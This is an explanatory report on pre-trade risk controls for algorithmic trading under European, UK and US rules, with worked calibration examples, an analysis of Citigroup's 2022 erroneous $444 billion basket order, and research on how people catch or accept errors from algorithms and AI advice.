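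ESMA expects firms to apply all five controls to every instrument that their algorithms trade. A firm can leave one out if it makes no sense for a particular strategy or if another control already serves the same purpose, but it must justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. Market makers' quotes go through the same checks as other orders, because anyone can trade against a quote once it is live. Exchanges run their own checks, but a firm cannot rely on those alone.

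### Limits on the whole order and on its pieces

Execution algorithms complicate limits on size. Suppose the broker selling the pension fund's 500,000 shares accepts parent orders of up to a million shares and child orders of up to 2,000. Three different faults could then occur:

- The trader types an extra zero, and the algorithm starts to sell five million shares in pieces of 500. Every child order is within its limit. Only the limit on the parent order stops the sale.
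- The trader types the right number, but a fault in the slicing code sends all 500,000 shares to the exchange as one order. The parent order is fine, and the limit on child orders catches the error.
- The algorithm sells the 500,000 shares correctly and then carries on selling. Neither limit is any help, because both the parent order and each new child order look normal. The broker needs a running total of the child orders, compared with the size of the parent.

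ESMA expects firms to have all three checks and considers limits on child orders alone insufficient. The third is the easiest to forget because it requires the software to track what it has already sent.

### Who agrees on the numbers

ESMA's expectations come from a joint exercise that national supervisors carried out in 2024, after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, which began with a mistaken order at Citigroup. ESMA concluded that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that they set and governed those controls in different ways, not always robustly. RTS 6 is law, but ESMA's 2026 briefing is non-binding, and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why.

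Under the briefing, the trading, risk management and compliance departments set the limits together, with support from IT. Traders know how the market behaves and what their strategies need. Risk managers match the limits to the losses the firm is willing to bear, and compliance staff add the legal constraints. Leaving the job to the trading desk alone would be risky because the desk loses income whenever a limit blocks a good order, while much of the damage from a bad order may fall on other people. But risk managers working alone could easily choose a collar that is too tight for a market they do not follow.

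Traders cannot override a hard block, and ESMA rules out workarounds such as splitting a blocked order or getting a colleague to agree. Before changing the limit, a firm must review it thoroughly, and risk management and compliance must take part in the change. If the trading desk can lift a block by itself, ESMA does not count it as a hard block. Where possible, firms should write hard limits into the algorithm's code.

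RTS 6 lets a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management has to verify the order, and a designated person has to authorise it. These checks take time, and a seller in a falling market may lose money while waiting. The delay seems worth accepting, because a hurried trader is likely to get an urgent order wrong in a falling market. Firms can shorten the delay by keeping the designated person on duty whenever the market is open.

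Soft blocks are optional under RTS 6, though ESMA strongly recommends them. They have lower thresholds than hard blocks, so they warn the trader and the monitoring staff before an order reaches the hard limit. ESMA recommends that dismissing a warning require an active step, such as re-entering the order's details. A run of soft blocks should also alert the monitoring staff, since it may mean an algorithm is behaving oddly. Risk management and compliance should ideally help to set the thresholds, but a firm may leave soft blocks to the desk or to individual traders if it trains them to choose sensible values.

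According to FINRA (2025), which oversees American brokers, some firms also require staff to write down why they released an order that triggered a soft block, and a supervisor later reviews the reasons. These records help the firm judge whether its warnings are useful.

A soft block only works if someone is there to respond, so it suits parent orders that a trader types in. Hard limits provide nearly all the control over child orders.

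### Calibrating a price collar

ESMA gives no formula for calibrating limits and expects firms to choose their own method, base it on quantitative data and document their reasons. The method should account for the type of trading, the instruments and venues, the firm's risk tolerance, and current prices, liquidity and volatility.

Suppose a firm uses a price collar that rejects any order priced more than 1% from a reference, such as the last trade price it recorded. Sensible orders usually differ from this reference because the market has moved since it was recorded. If the standard deviation of these differences is 0.2% on a quiet day and 0.8% on a volatile day, the 1% limit is five standard deviations from the reference on the quiet day but only 1.25 on the volatile day.

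The table shows how many ordinary orders the collar stops, and whether it also stops an order mistakenly priced 3% from the reference. The "normal" column uses a bell curve for the gaps. The "fat tails" column uses a distribution with the same standard deviation but more extreme values (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), which is often closer to how market prices behave.

| Day | Standard deviation | Collar | Ordinary orders stopped, normal | Ordinary orders stopped, fat tails | 3% error |
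|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Quiet | 0.2% | 1% | 0.00006% | 0.3% | Stopped |
| Volatile | 0.8% | 1% | 21% | 12% | Stopped |
| Volatile | 0.8% | 4% | 0.00006% | 0.3% | Let through |
| Volatile | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% | Stopped |

Leaving the collar at 1% blocks about a fifth of the firm's ordinary orders on a volatile day, assuming a normal distribution, and these may include orders the firm needs to reduce its risk. Widening the collar to 4% restores the original five standard deviations and lets those orders through, but it also lets the 3% error reach the market.

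For the same standard deviation, a fat-tailed distribution has more small gaps and more very large ones than a normal distribution, and fewer in between. A collar at 1.25 standard deviations therefore stops 12% of ordinary orders instead of 21%, but one at five standard deviations stops over 5,000 times as many as it would under a normal distribution. At five standard deviations, a firm that sends 1,000 orders a day would expect about three false alarms a day if the tails are fat, instead of one in about seven years. A firm cannot tell how often such a collar will stop ordinary orders until it has looked at its own data.

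A collar of 2.5% is a reasonable compromise here. It stops the 3% error and blocks roughly one ordinary order in 80, even with fat tails, but it would let a 2% error through. On a day when sensible orders are often 2% from the reference, no collar can separate them from orders that are mistakenly 2% away.

Other limits can keep the loss from such an error small, however. If a share costs €20 and the firm caps child orders at 500 shares, selling a child order 3% too low costs at most €300. The same error on a single order for 500,000 shares could cost €300,000. A firm that widens its collar in a volatile market should therefore consider reducing its maximum order size too.

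### Which reference price?

The firm could also keep the 1% collar and use a more recent reference price. If prices follow a random walk, the typical gap grows with the square root of the reference price's age. To cut the standard deviation from 0.8% to 0.2%, the reference has to be one-sixteenth as old, for instance one second instead of sixteen.

However, a fresh reference follows the market down even when the firm's own orders are driving the fall. Ten child orders could each sell at 0.5% below the last trade and pass a 1% collar, while the price falls by about 5%. RTS 6 requires collars that work over a period of time as well as order by order. FINRA describes one way to do this, in which the broker records the market price when it sends the first child order and measures the later ones against it. Using this fixed reference alongside the fresh one lets the firm catch gradual slides as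 well as typing errors.

Reference prices can also disappear. Equiduct, a European trading venue, normally uses the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. In an example from its *Risk Management Specification* (2025), the bid is 10.15, the ask is 10.25 and the collar is 3% from the midpoint of 10.20. The exchange accepts a buy order at 10.50, 2.9% away, and rejects one at 10.55, 3.4% away. If there is no valid quote, perhaps because the share's main market has halted trading, the exchange uses the last trade, or the previous day's closing price if there has been no trade that day.

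The closing price is a poor reference after bad news overnight. If a share closed at 10.20 and traders now agree it is worth 9.00, a 3% collar around the old price rejects every order near the new one. At Equiduct, a change to the setting takes effect only on the next trading day, so a firm trading there can't count on a wider collar during a turbulent session.

### Changing the limits when the market changes

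RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as prices and liquidity change the impact of their orders. ESMA also considers it good practice, where feasible, for firms to measure that impact and update their pre-trade controls during the day.

Automatic updates carry their own risk because a faulty algorithm can move the price and raise measured volatility. A collar that widens with volatility then lets more of the faulty orders through. People should therefore set the collar's maximum width in advance, and that maximum should not depend on the day's volatility.

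The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. It set out its expectations for trading controls in *Algorithmic trading* (SS5/18, 2018). Each firm should keep an inventory of its risk controls that records every control's current setting, who may change it and, where appropriate, which other values staff can choose without further approval. A bank could approve a 1% collar for normal days and 2.5% for volatile ones, and require its risk managers to authorise anything wider. The PRA also expects calibration to cover stressed markets, both historical and hypothetical, so the bank would have to work out the 2.5% in advance.

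After setting the limits, firms have to check whether the numbers still make sense. ESMA expects them, at a minimum, to count how often each control triggers over a set period and to use those counts when they recalibrate. It prescribes no schedule for recalibration, and the right frequency depends on how quickly the inputs change. Firms should test the controls again after each recalibration.

In the example with fat tails, three blocked orders in a thousand would be normal. A hundred could mean that volatility has risen, the reference price is stale, or an algorithm has gone wrong. The firm would need to look at the orders to find out which. If a control hasn't triggered for a year, the desk may be well run, or the limit may be so loose that no order could reach it.

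### When a learned model supplies the signal

The five controls check orders without regard to their source, even when a machine-learning forecast prompted them. ESMA still expects firms to consider such forecasts when they calibrate the controls, including the possible effect of the full range of signals a model could send. It mentions reinforcement learning, deep learning, neural networks and generative AI.

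Suppose a program buys 100 shares for every 0.01% by which a model expects the price to rise. During testing, the forecasts never exceeded 0.2%, so no order exceeded 2,000 shares. In a market unlike any in its training data, the model might forecast a rise of 3%, and the program would order 30,000 shares. The firm needs a volume limit based on what the market can absorb, because the tests don't show how large an order could get.

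A wrong forecast of ordinary size is harder to stop. If the model keeps predicting a rise of 0.2% while the price falls, the firm keeps buying. Each order is for 2,000 shares at a normal price, so neither the collar nor the size limits will block it. The throttle may stop the program after enough orders, and a limit on the total position certainly should.

Retraining can also make old limits obsolete, because the new version of the model may trade more often or in larger sizes than the version the firm set them for. ESMA therefore expects firms to consider the possible impact of signals when they decide how often to recalibrate, but it does not say how a firm should establish the full range of a neural network's output. A firm can solve this by capping the forecast in ordinary code before anything trades on it. In the example, a cap of 0.5% would limit every order to 5,000 shares, whatever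 the model predicted.

### Who is in charge under American and British rules

In the United States, the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders. It focuses mainly on how much money a broker could lose. Brokers must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for their own trading, and block any order that would exceed either. They must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. Unlike RTS 6, the rule does not list message limits or throttles separately. It covers securities but not ordinary futures.

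The SEC requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker's own staff may decide to change a limit, even during the trading day, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker can't hand control to another broker simply because they belong to the same group. It also can't send an order that breaches a limit and then try to cancel it quickly, because the order might trade first.

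The SEC's staff let the broker set each customer's limits using "reasonable business judgment", based on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns. But the broker should be able to show why it chose a limit, how the limit meaningfully reduces its exposure, and how it checks that the limit still fits. A credit limit of $1 billion for a customer who trades $5 million a day would be hard to defend. A broker may raise a limit after it has been triggered if the increase is appropriate in the circumstances and the broker documents its reasons.

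A broker connected to several exchanges also has to keep the total across them within the limit. It can divide a $5 million limit into $1 million at each of five exchanges, which is simple and safe. But a customer who has used up the allowance at one exchange can't trade there, even with $4 million unused elsewhere.

The SEC proposed changes to the rule in June 2026 as part of a larger package (SEC, 2026). *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as conforming amendments that follow from the plan to abolish other trading rules. The changes do not seem to target the requirement of direct and exclusive control.

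SS5/18 sets out what the PRA expects and applies alongside the UK's version of RTS 6. It also covers trading that RTS 6 leaves out, such as spot foreign exchange. Its list of minimum controls includes two that are particularly relevant in volatile markets. One deals with stale data, and the other limits the size of orders and positions, including in relation to market liquidity. A limit set in relation to liquidity should halve if liquidity halves.

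The PRA expects the board or its risk committee to approve the system of oversight, and a named senior manager to take responsibility for algorithmic trading. Every algorithm and risk control has an owner. Risk managers must have the authority to challenge the trading desk and, if necessary, restrict its trading or impose further limits.

The PRA also covers controls built into the trading desk's own software, which risk managers may not be able to access. In that case, the firm needs a policy that says who will change a setting when risk management asks. Otherwise, risk managers may be responsible for a limit that only the traders can change.

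European and American regulators agree that the people who profit from an order should not make the final decision on its limits. They differ mainly in how they assign responsibility. ESMA names the departments that should take part, the SEC holds the broker and its chief executive responsible, and the PRA wants each control to have an owner. The PRA's approach is probably the most useful on a volatile day, because someone has to know whom to call.

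### Software from vendors and orders from clients

Many firms buy or rent their algorithms, and the limits that come with the software reflect the vendor's idea of a typical customer. ESMA holds the firm that uses the software responsible for setting, calibrating and testing its pre-trade controls. If the firm can't meet a technical requirement because it doesn't control the system, it can have the vendor guarantee compliance in the contract, but it remains responsible. The firm should also take an active part in choosing the limits, so even one that outsources its whole risk management department needs someone inside who helps to set them.

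American brokers may use a vendor's risk controls as long as the vendor is independent of the customer whose orders it checks. The vendor may change a setting only when the broker specifically tells it to. The SEC's staff do not accept the vendor's assurances alone as proof that the controls work, even if the vendor is an exchange. The PRA likewise expects banks to test vendors' algorithms before using them.

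Some brokers let hedge funds and other clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's name, which is called direct electronic access in Europe. Before the American rule took effect, some brokers gave clients "naked" access, with no pre-trade checks, and others relied on clients' assurances that they had suitable controls. The SEC ended both practices, reasoning that the broker is legally responsible for the orders and that a client that controlled its own limits would be policing itself.

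Firms that commented on the proposal raised some reasonable objections. A client may have better technology than its broker and understand its own strategy better. When a chain of brokers handles an order, the one that deals with the investor knows most about that investor. One firm warned that the delay from an independent check could destroy some traders' business model. The SEC partly accepted the objection about chains of brokers. A broker may assign certain regulatory checks, but never the financial limits, to another broker that is closer to the investor, if it first does a thorough review and puts the arrangement in a written contract.

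Keeping the broker in control of the financial limits seems right, because a client that is losing money fast has the strongest reason to want a higher limit, and the broker may have to pay if the client cannot. Clients can still add stricter limits of their own.

European rules are similar. According to ESMA, a firm that provides direct access must apply its own controls to every client order, base them on the client's credit and risk limits, and keep the sole right to change them. A client that trades by algorithm must also have controls, so its orders pass through two sets, and the tighter limit applies. If a client widens its collar to 4% on a volatile day and its broker stays at 2%, the broker will reject some orders that the client considers sensible. The client can't change the broker's limit, so it should find out beforehand whom to ask and how long an answer takes.

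### What supervisors have found

The best recent evidence on how firms handle these controls is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten large, medium and small principal (proprietary) trading firms. The regulator read the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data, and met with them to discuss particular areas.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, in most cases calibrated to the type of algorithm and asset. Many ran the checks on internal servers, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

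The FCA found that some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the controls. Some compliance staff had little oversight of the controls and a poor understanding of how they worked. Some firms that used vendors' algorithms also lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendors had developed them.

These gaps may do little harm on an ordinary day, when nobody needs to change the limits. When volatility quadruples, someone has to decide whether to widen a collar. If the control has no clear owner, the firm may lose time finding out who can decide, or whoever has access to the setting may change it. Compliance staff who do not understand the control can hardly object. Setting limits jointly, as ESMA recommends, also achieves little if one of the three departments can only agree to what the others propose.

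In its review, the FCA did not publish how many of the ten firms had each weakness or the values of any limits, so readers cannot tell from the word "adequate" how a particular collar would perform in a crisis. The firms also specialised in algorithmic trading, and most wrote their own programs. Banks and brokers that buy software from vendors may do worse.

FINRA's findings on American brokers are less favourable, although it reports selected problems and does not say how common they are. Some brokers set limits that were unreasonable for their business, or could not show why they had chosen them. Others set price and size limits without considering how much liquidity was available or how quickly it returned after a large trade. Some excluded certain aggressively priced order types from their price checks, and some let an exchange or trading system set their financial limits.

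Brokers also changed limits during the day without proper approval, and some failed to ensure that temporary changes expired. If someone widens a collar to 4% on a volatile Tuesday and forgets to reset it, a 3% error will get through on a quiet Friday, when a 4% move is twenty standard deviations. FINRA recommends a documented process for returning limits to their original values, and regular checks on any software meant to do this automatically.

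## Do people catch the errors that automatic checks let through?

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares but approved a sale more than three thousand times larger. Hundreds of warnings and a final confirmation prompt had first appeared on the trader's screen. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning almost minute by minute. Few other public records describe in such detail how professionals respond to a computer's approval prompts.

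### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader worked on the Delta 1 desk, which sells clients products that track the price of shares and indices. A client had asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World index, so the desk needed to sell shares to offset its risk. It was a bank holiday in Britain. The spreadsheet tool that traders often used to break an index into individual shares was not working. At 08:54 the trader entered the European part of the hedge directly into the order management system, the software the desk uses to enter and track its orders.

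The system had two fields for the size of a basket, one for its value in dollars and one for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the 349 sell orders the system created, for shares in 13 countries, totaled $444 billion.

The trader checked the size but looked at only one field, which normally displays the basket's value at a reference price. The data feed for that price was down, and the software used −1 instead. Multiplying 58 million units by −1 gave −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Several other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

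Hard blocks then cancelled every order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. The trader approved the rest, and they went to a VWAP algorithm in Citigroup's execution system. The FCA traced the basket through each stage:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancel the largest orders | 58 | $248bn |
| The trader approves the rest | 291 | $196bn |
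| The execution system rejects some on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| The VWAP algorithm starts selling | 284 | $189bn |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders still active when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. It didn't sell more partly because the algorithm had scheduled the sale over the rest of the day. Even so, within five minutes of the first sales, the MSCI index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA says only that the sales "coincided" with the falls, but an unplanned sale of this size on a quiet holiday morning was very likely the main cause.

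Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine also covered weaknesses in the firm's trading controls going back to 2018.

### 711 warnings in one window

The warnings appeared at 08:56 in a single pop-up window with 711 lines, 65 for hard blocks and 646 for soft blocks. The window displayed 18 lines at a time, and reading all 711 at two seconds a line would have taken almost 24 minutes. The software did not require the trader to scroll down. It had two buttons, one to override the soft blocks and one to cancel everything. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the full list.

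The most relevant warning was at the bottom. The desk had a soft limit of $100 million on the value of a whole basket, and this basket triggered it. But because of the same missing data, the message showed only that the system could not find the total. A check that can't calculate a value should treat the order as over the limit. That would hold up some good baskets whenever a feed fails, but the trader would then have to establish the value another way, which was needed here.

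People who see many harmless warnings tend to stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The PRA found signs of it in an incident on the same desk 18 months earlier, in November 2020. A trader closed a pop-up about price limits and later explained that traders often received it because of problems with market data. That time the warning was about a real fault, as a software update had applied a restriction meant for clients' orders to the firm's own trades. The loss was minor. An internal audit in August 2020 had already found that managers did not monitor whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

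Dismissing warnings can be a sensible habit for a trader. Suppose a desk gets 20 harmless warnings a day, 250 days a year, and makes one serious error in that time. About one warning in 5,000 matters, so a trader who dismisses all of them is right 99.98% of the time. The firm needs to remove most of the harmless warnings and put the most serious ones at the top, because telling the trader to concentrate harder is unlikely to help much.

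But the length of the list can't be the whole explanation, because after the pop-up the trader also clicked OK on a final confirmation box that required no scrolling. It showed the number of orders and a single, accurate total of about $196 billion. The trader had already seen a figure that matched the intended sale, and may have stopped looking for evidence against it. This would fit automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other information contradicts it, though the notices do not record what the trader was thinking.

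An active step, such as typing in the intended value, would have helped only if the software had compared that value with the basket's actual value, because the trader would presumably have typed 58,000,000 without suspecting a mistake.

A hard limit on the size of the whole basket would not have relied on anyone noticing the error. Citigroup's Delta 1 desk in New York had used one since 2013, and it stood at $4 billion at the time of the incident, but the London desk had none. According to the FCA, such a limit would have stopped the entire sale. Citigroup also had a limit for orders that bypassed its algorithms, which blocked any order for more than 95% of a share's average daily volume. Applying that limit to this sale would have stopped all of it too. The firm added both limits to the London system on 13 May, and cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million.

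Even the new basket limit is almost 70 times the sale the trader intended, so catching a $3 billion mistake would still depend on the other controls. The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders from one basket as far too large but assessed the other 291 separately. If a sixth of the orders in a basket are far too large, the rest are probably wrong too, and the software could hold the whole basket until someone has looked at it.

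### Fourteen minutes of monitoring

Other staff were supposed to monitor orders from Citigroup's own traders. The service desk that normally did this was on scheduled leave and had handed over to the electronic execution desk, which usually looked after external clients. The handover took place at 08:48, eight minutes before the sale began. The FCA also found that the monitoring was understaffed, with one position unfilled for a year.

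Within six seconds, the execution desk's screen received 284 alerts about orders worth more than $25 million each. The screen clearly showed that they all came from one trader, but the person on duty did not escalate them. As share prices fell, the desk answered questions from clients, called trading desks within the firm and searched newswires for the cause. After the trader had cancelled the orders, a senior manager told the desk that Citigroup was responsible.

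A separate team monitored for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the execution desk at 09:31, which was 20 minutes after the cancellation. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader who made the error also caught it. At 09:07, the trader opened the risk system to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. The trader expected the desk to have a long position of $1.075 billion, which would gain if prices rose. Instead, the system showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket.

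This check worked where the others failed because the trader expected a specific number and saw a very different one. It was also lucky, since the trader had opened the system for another reason. A firm could automate the comparison by having software test, before the first order goes out, that a hedge is not much larger than the exposure it is meant to offset.

Automatic controls cancelled, rejected or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%. They would have stopped more if people had maintained them better. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by a set percentage after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because of pandemic volatility, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On 2 May, the control suspended only eight orders.

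People can also make a problem worse when they step in. The PRA describes an earlier incident, from May 2018, in which a Citigroup client wanted to move a large holding from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two by hand and got the first part, for two million shares, into the closing auction with no price limit. They did not notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Each step the staff took made sense for the purchase alone, but the monitoring screen had not linked the two orders or ranked its alerts by size.

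### What floor brokers added in March 2020

Besides approving and monitoring, some people in markets trade, and the pandemic let researchers measure how much difference they make. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was the only one of 13 American stock exchanges that still had human floor traders. It closed its floor on 23 March 2020 and continued trading electronically.

In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) compared how trading in NYSE shares changed after the floor closed with how it changed in shares listed on Nasdaq, which has no floor, and attributed the difference to the closure. If the typical spread had risen from 10 to 16 cents on the NYSE and from 10 to 14 cents on Nasdaq, for example, they would attribute two of the six cents to the closure. The comparison matters because the pandemic made trading more expensive everywhere. Kolchin's *The NYSE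 Trading Floor Reopened*, a review of market data for the American securities industry's trade association, reports a 53% rise in the average spread.

Spreads and pricing errors both rose more for the NYSE shares. A pricing error is a temporary gap between a share's market price and its underlying value. The University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works, puts the increase in these errors at 2–6%. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when the work is least routine. After examining two partial reopenings of the floor as well, Brogaard and colleagues concluded that meeting in person helps traders pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch's other explanation was that clients can give a floor broker some latitude in handling an order.

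During the closure, the exchange's designated market makers, who have a duty to keep trading in their shares orderly, continued to work remotely, but floor brokers could not trade at all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). The study of the closure therefore measures what brokers and face-to-face contact contribute. It is good evidence for letting experienced people handle large, awkward orders, but little evidence for having someone approve an algorithm's orders, because that was not the floor brokers' job.

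The benefit at the close is also disputed. Hu and Murphy, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that the NYSE's indicative closing prices, published before the auction to show where the price is heading, became more accurate once the floor had shut. In *Vestigial Tails?*, they report that price changes in the closing auction are more likely to reverse on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, a sign that the closing price was temporarily off. They point to the NYSE's practice of accepting late auction orders through floor brokers and leaving those orders out of its indicative price until 3:55 pm, five minutes after the deadline for everyone else.

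Both sets of findings could be right because they measure different things. A broker who can wait until the last minute may get a client a better price while leaving other investors less well informed. Some of the floor's apparent value at the close may therefore come from its special rules rather than from anyone's judgement.

### Currency algorithms in the same month

In currency markets, the same turbulence tested people already using execution algorithms. The Bank for International Settlements' *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) draws on a survey of 70 market participants and interviews with providers and users. The organisation, which serves central banks, estimated that these algorithms carried out 10–20% of spot currency trading, meaning trades for near-immediate delivery.

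Volatility in most currencies more than quadrupled in March 2020 from its level earlier in the year. Most providers said the use of their algorithms more than doubled, mainly because the alternative had become expensive. A client can instead ask a dealer for one price for the whole amount, which passes the risk to the dealer, but dealers had widened their spreads, especially for large trades. Algorithms that waited for someone to trade with generally did better.

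Users moved towards slower algorithms, accepting more risk from price movements in return for lower trading costs. This runs against the usual worry that frightened traders will choose the fastest algorithm to get out. The Bank for International Settlements called the shift surprising.

The algorithms that adapted to market conditions did better than simple ones that sold equal amounts over time. But some of the adaptive ones could not adjust fast enough to the sudden change at the end of February, and people had to retune them by hand.

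These findings come from professionals using real money, but much of the evidence is from the firms that sell the algorithms. The report does not count how often people intervened or measure whether intervening improved the results. It also describes the volatility as high but not extreme, and warns against drawing conclusions about a real crash.

Some providers alert users partway through an order if market conditions change significantly, and let them speed up, pause or cancel it. This decision is much better suited to a person than the one the Citigroup trader faced, because it concerns a single order, conditions have changed, and the user may have information the program lacks, such as whether the client can wait until tomorrow.

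Five of the 15 central banks in the survey used execution algorithms, always with human oversight and only during their main trading hours. The study also lists inexperienced staff working outside a currency's main time zone as one factor in past flash events, sudden price collapses or jumps that quickly reverse. Citigroup's cover desk on a bank holiday had a similar weakness. Firms tend to have the fewest experienced people on duty when few others are trading, which is also when a mistaken order moves prices most.

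### Following advice and overriding it

A desk that wants to know whether its traders' judgement helps has to look at their decisions when they agree with the model as well as when they disagree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which participants in Germany judged market listings with advice from an AI system, sorts the outcomes like this:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
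|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| The person overrides it | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Some people reject advice because they regard an algorithm as inferior, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A low override rate could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it, so the rate alone doesn't show whether oversight is good.

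*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. The teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Both rates are low, and the teams were slightly too cautious overall.

However, when AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, they misled initially correct teams more than 10% of the time. When one system confirmed a team's own wrong answer, the team missed the correct advice 64.5% of the time. The Citigroup trader also held a wrong belief that a computer seemed to confirm. Trading firms that use a second model to check the first face a similar risk, because two models trained on similar data can easily be wrong together, and their agreement will make a trader less likely to object.

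The teams that were best at answering questions were not the best at using the AI. Some strong teams ignored good advice, and some weak ones accepted bad advice. If the same holds on a trading desk, a firm can't assume that its most profitable trader will also be the best at supervising an algorithm.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that users who reported high trust in an AI assistant were more likely to accept its wrong advice (over-reliance), and those who reported low trust were more likely to reject its right advice (under-reliance). Trust had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.78 with over-reliance and −0.74 to −0.90 with under-reliance. The researchers grouped the decisions by level of trust before calculating these figures, which usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is for individual decisions. The pattern still suggests that people who trust a trading model because it has been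 right for months may accept its wrong advice when a volatile market suddenly changes.

A trader's response to a forecast can be measured more finely than as accept or reject. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their own estimate towards the advice. Suppose a trader expects a share to close at 20.00, the model forecasts 19.60, and the trader settles on 19.90. The trader has moved 0.10 of the 0.40 gap, so the weight is 0.25. A desk could calculate this for every forecast and check whether traders give the model more weight on days when its forecasts prove more accurate.

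*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) found that changing people's confidence in their own judgement can reduce both kinds of error. In its hypothetical example, experts predict the direction of a share price correctly 65% of the time and an AI system only 55%, but a market shock makes the experts doubt themselves and follow the AI's less accurate forecast. The paper proposes software that detects the low confidence and changes the tone of the news summaries the experts read.

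The diagnosis is plausible, but the remedy seems a bad idea for a trading desk. It hides information about how negative the news is, and it assumes that the software can detect when the expert is the better forecaster. If it could, it could display this to the expert. Showing the model's recent accuracy in similar markets would be more honest and probably as useful.

None of these experiments tested professional traders deciding on real orders. The evidence on professionals comes from Citigroup, the NYSE floor and the currency markets, where researchers could not control the conditions or randomly assign traders to follow or override a model. So it is unclear how often professional traders are right when they overrule an algorithm in a volatile market.

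Firms could find out from their own records whether people catch these errors, but they would have to keep those records. Citigroup's managers did not review overrides of soft blocks. Between January 2020 and February 2021, its equity derivatives traders also made about 985 changes to the maximum size in an automated quoting system without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Of these changes, 31 raised the limit. The PRA does not say how many of the changes were sensible, and a desk that does not record why it made each change would struggle to work this out later.

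### When an override pays

The value of overriding depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on the trader's skill. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 trades. Each bad trade that goes through costs €2,000, and each good trade that the trader blocks costs €1,000. A steady trader blocks 60% of the bad trades and 10% of the good ones. A nervous trader blocks the same share of the bad trades but half of the good ones. With these invented numbers, the results are:

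| Market | Trader | Bad trades blocked | Good trades blocked | Net effect |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calm, 5% of trades bad | Steady | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | −€35,000 |
| Volatile, 20% of trades bad | Steady | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | +€160,000 |
| Volatile, 20% of trades bad | Nervous | 120 of 200 | 400 of 800 | −€160,000 |

The steady trader loses money in the calm market because there are few bad trades to catch, but is valuable when the model starts to fail. A firm that looked only at calm months would conclude that overrides waste money and might remove the trader's power to intervene just before it became useful. The nervous trader catches as many errors as the steady one, but blocks so many good trades that the firm would be better off without the intervention.

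This also explains why a trader's record of good catches is misleading by itself. People remember the 120 bad trades that the nervous trader stopped. The trader also stopped 400 good trades, but the accounts don't show the lost profit unless the firm works out what those trades would have earned.

### Which decisions suit people

The best argument for keeping people in the decision is that they have information the program lacks. A trader may know that the client can wait, that a price jump came from a takeover rumour, or that half the market is on holiday. The March 2020 evidence supports this for unusual conditions, since people chose slower algorithms and retuned the ones that could not keep up. These decisions concern a whole order or strategy, and people usually have time to think about them.

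Clicking a button does not give a person the means to check what they are approving, which weakens the argument that human approval makes someone responsible. Clients and regulators do need someone who can explain a decision, and a named person who can stop a strategy is more likely to act than a group whose members each assume someone else will. But in the Citigroup case, where a trader's typing error set off the basket, the regulators fined the firm and concluded that its controls should have stopped it. That seems fair, because a firm that asks for approval of 646 soft warnings at once can't reasonably expect the approver to answer for each of them.

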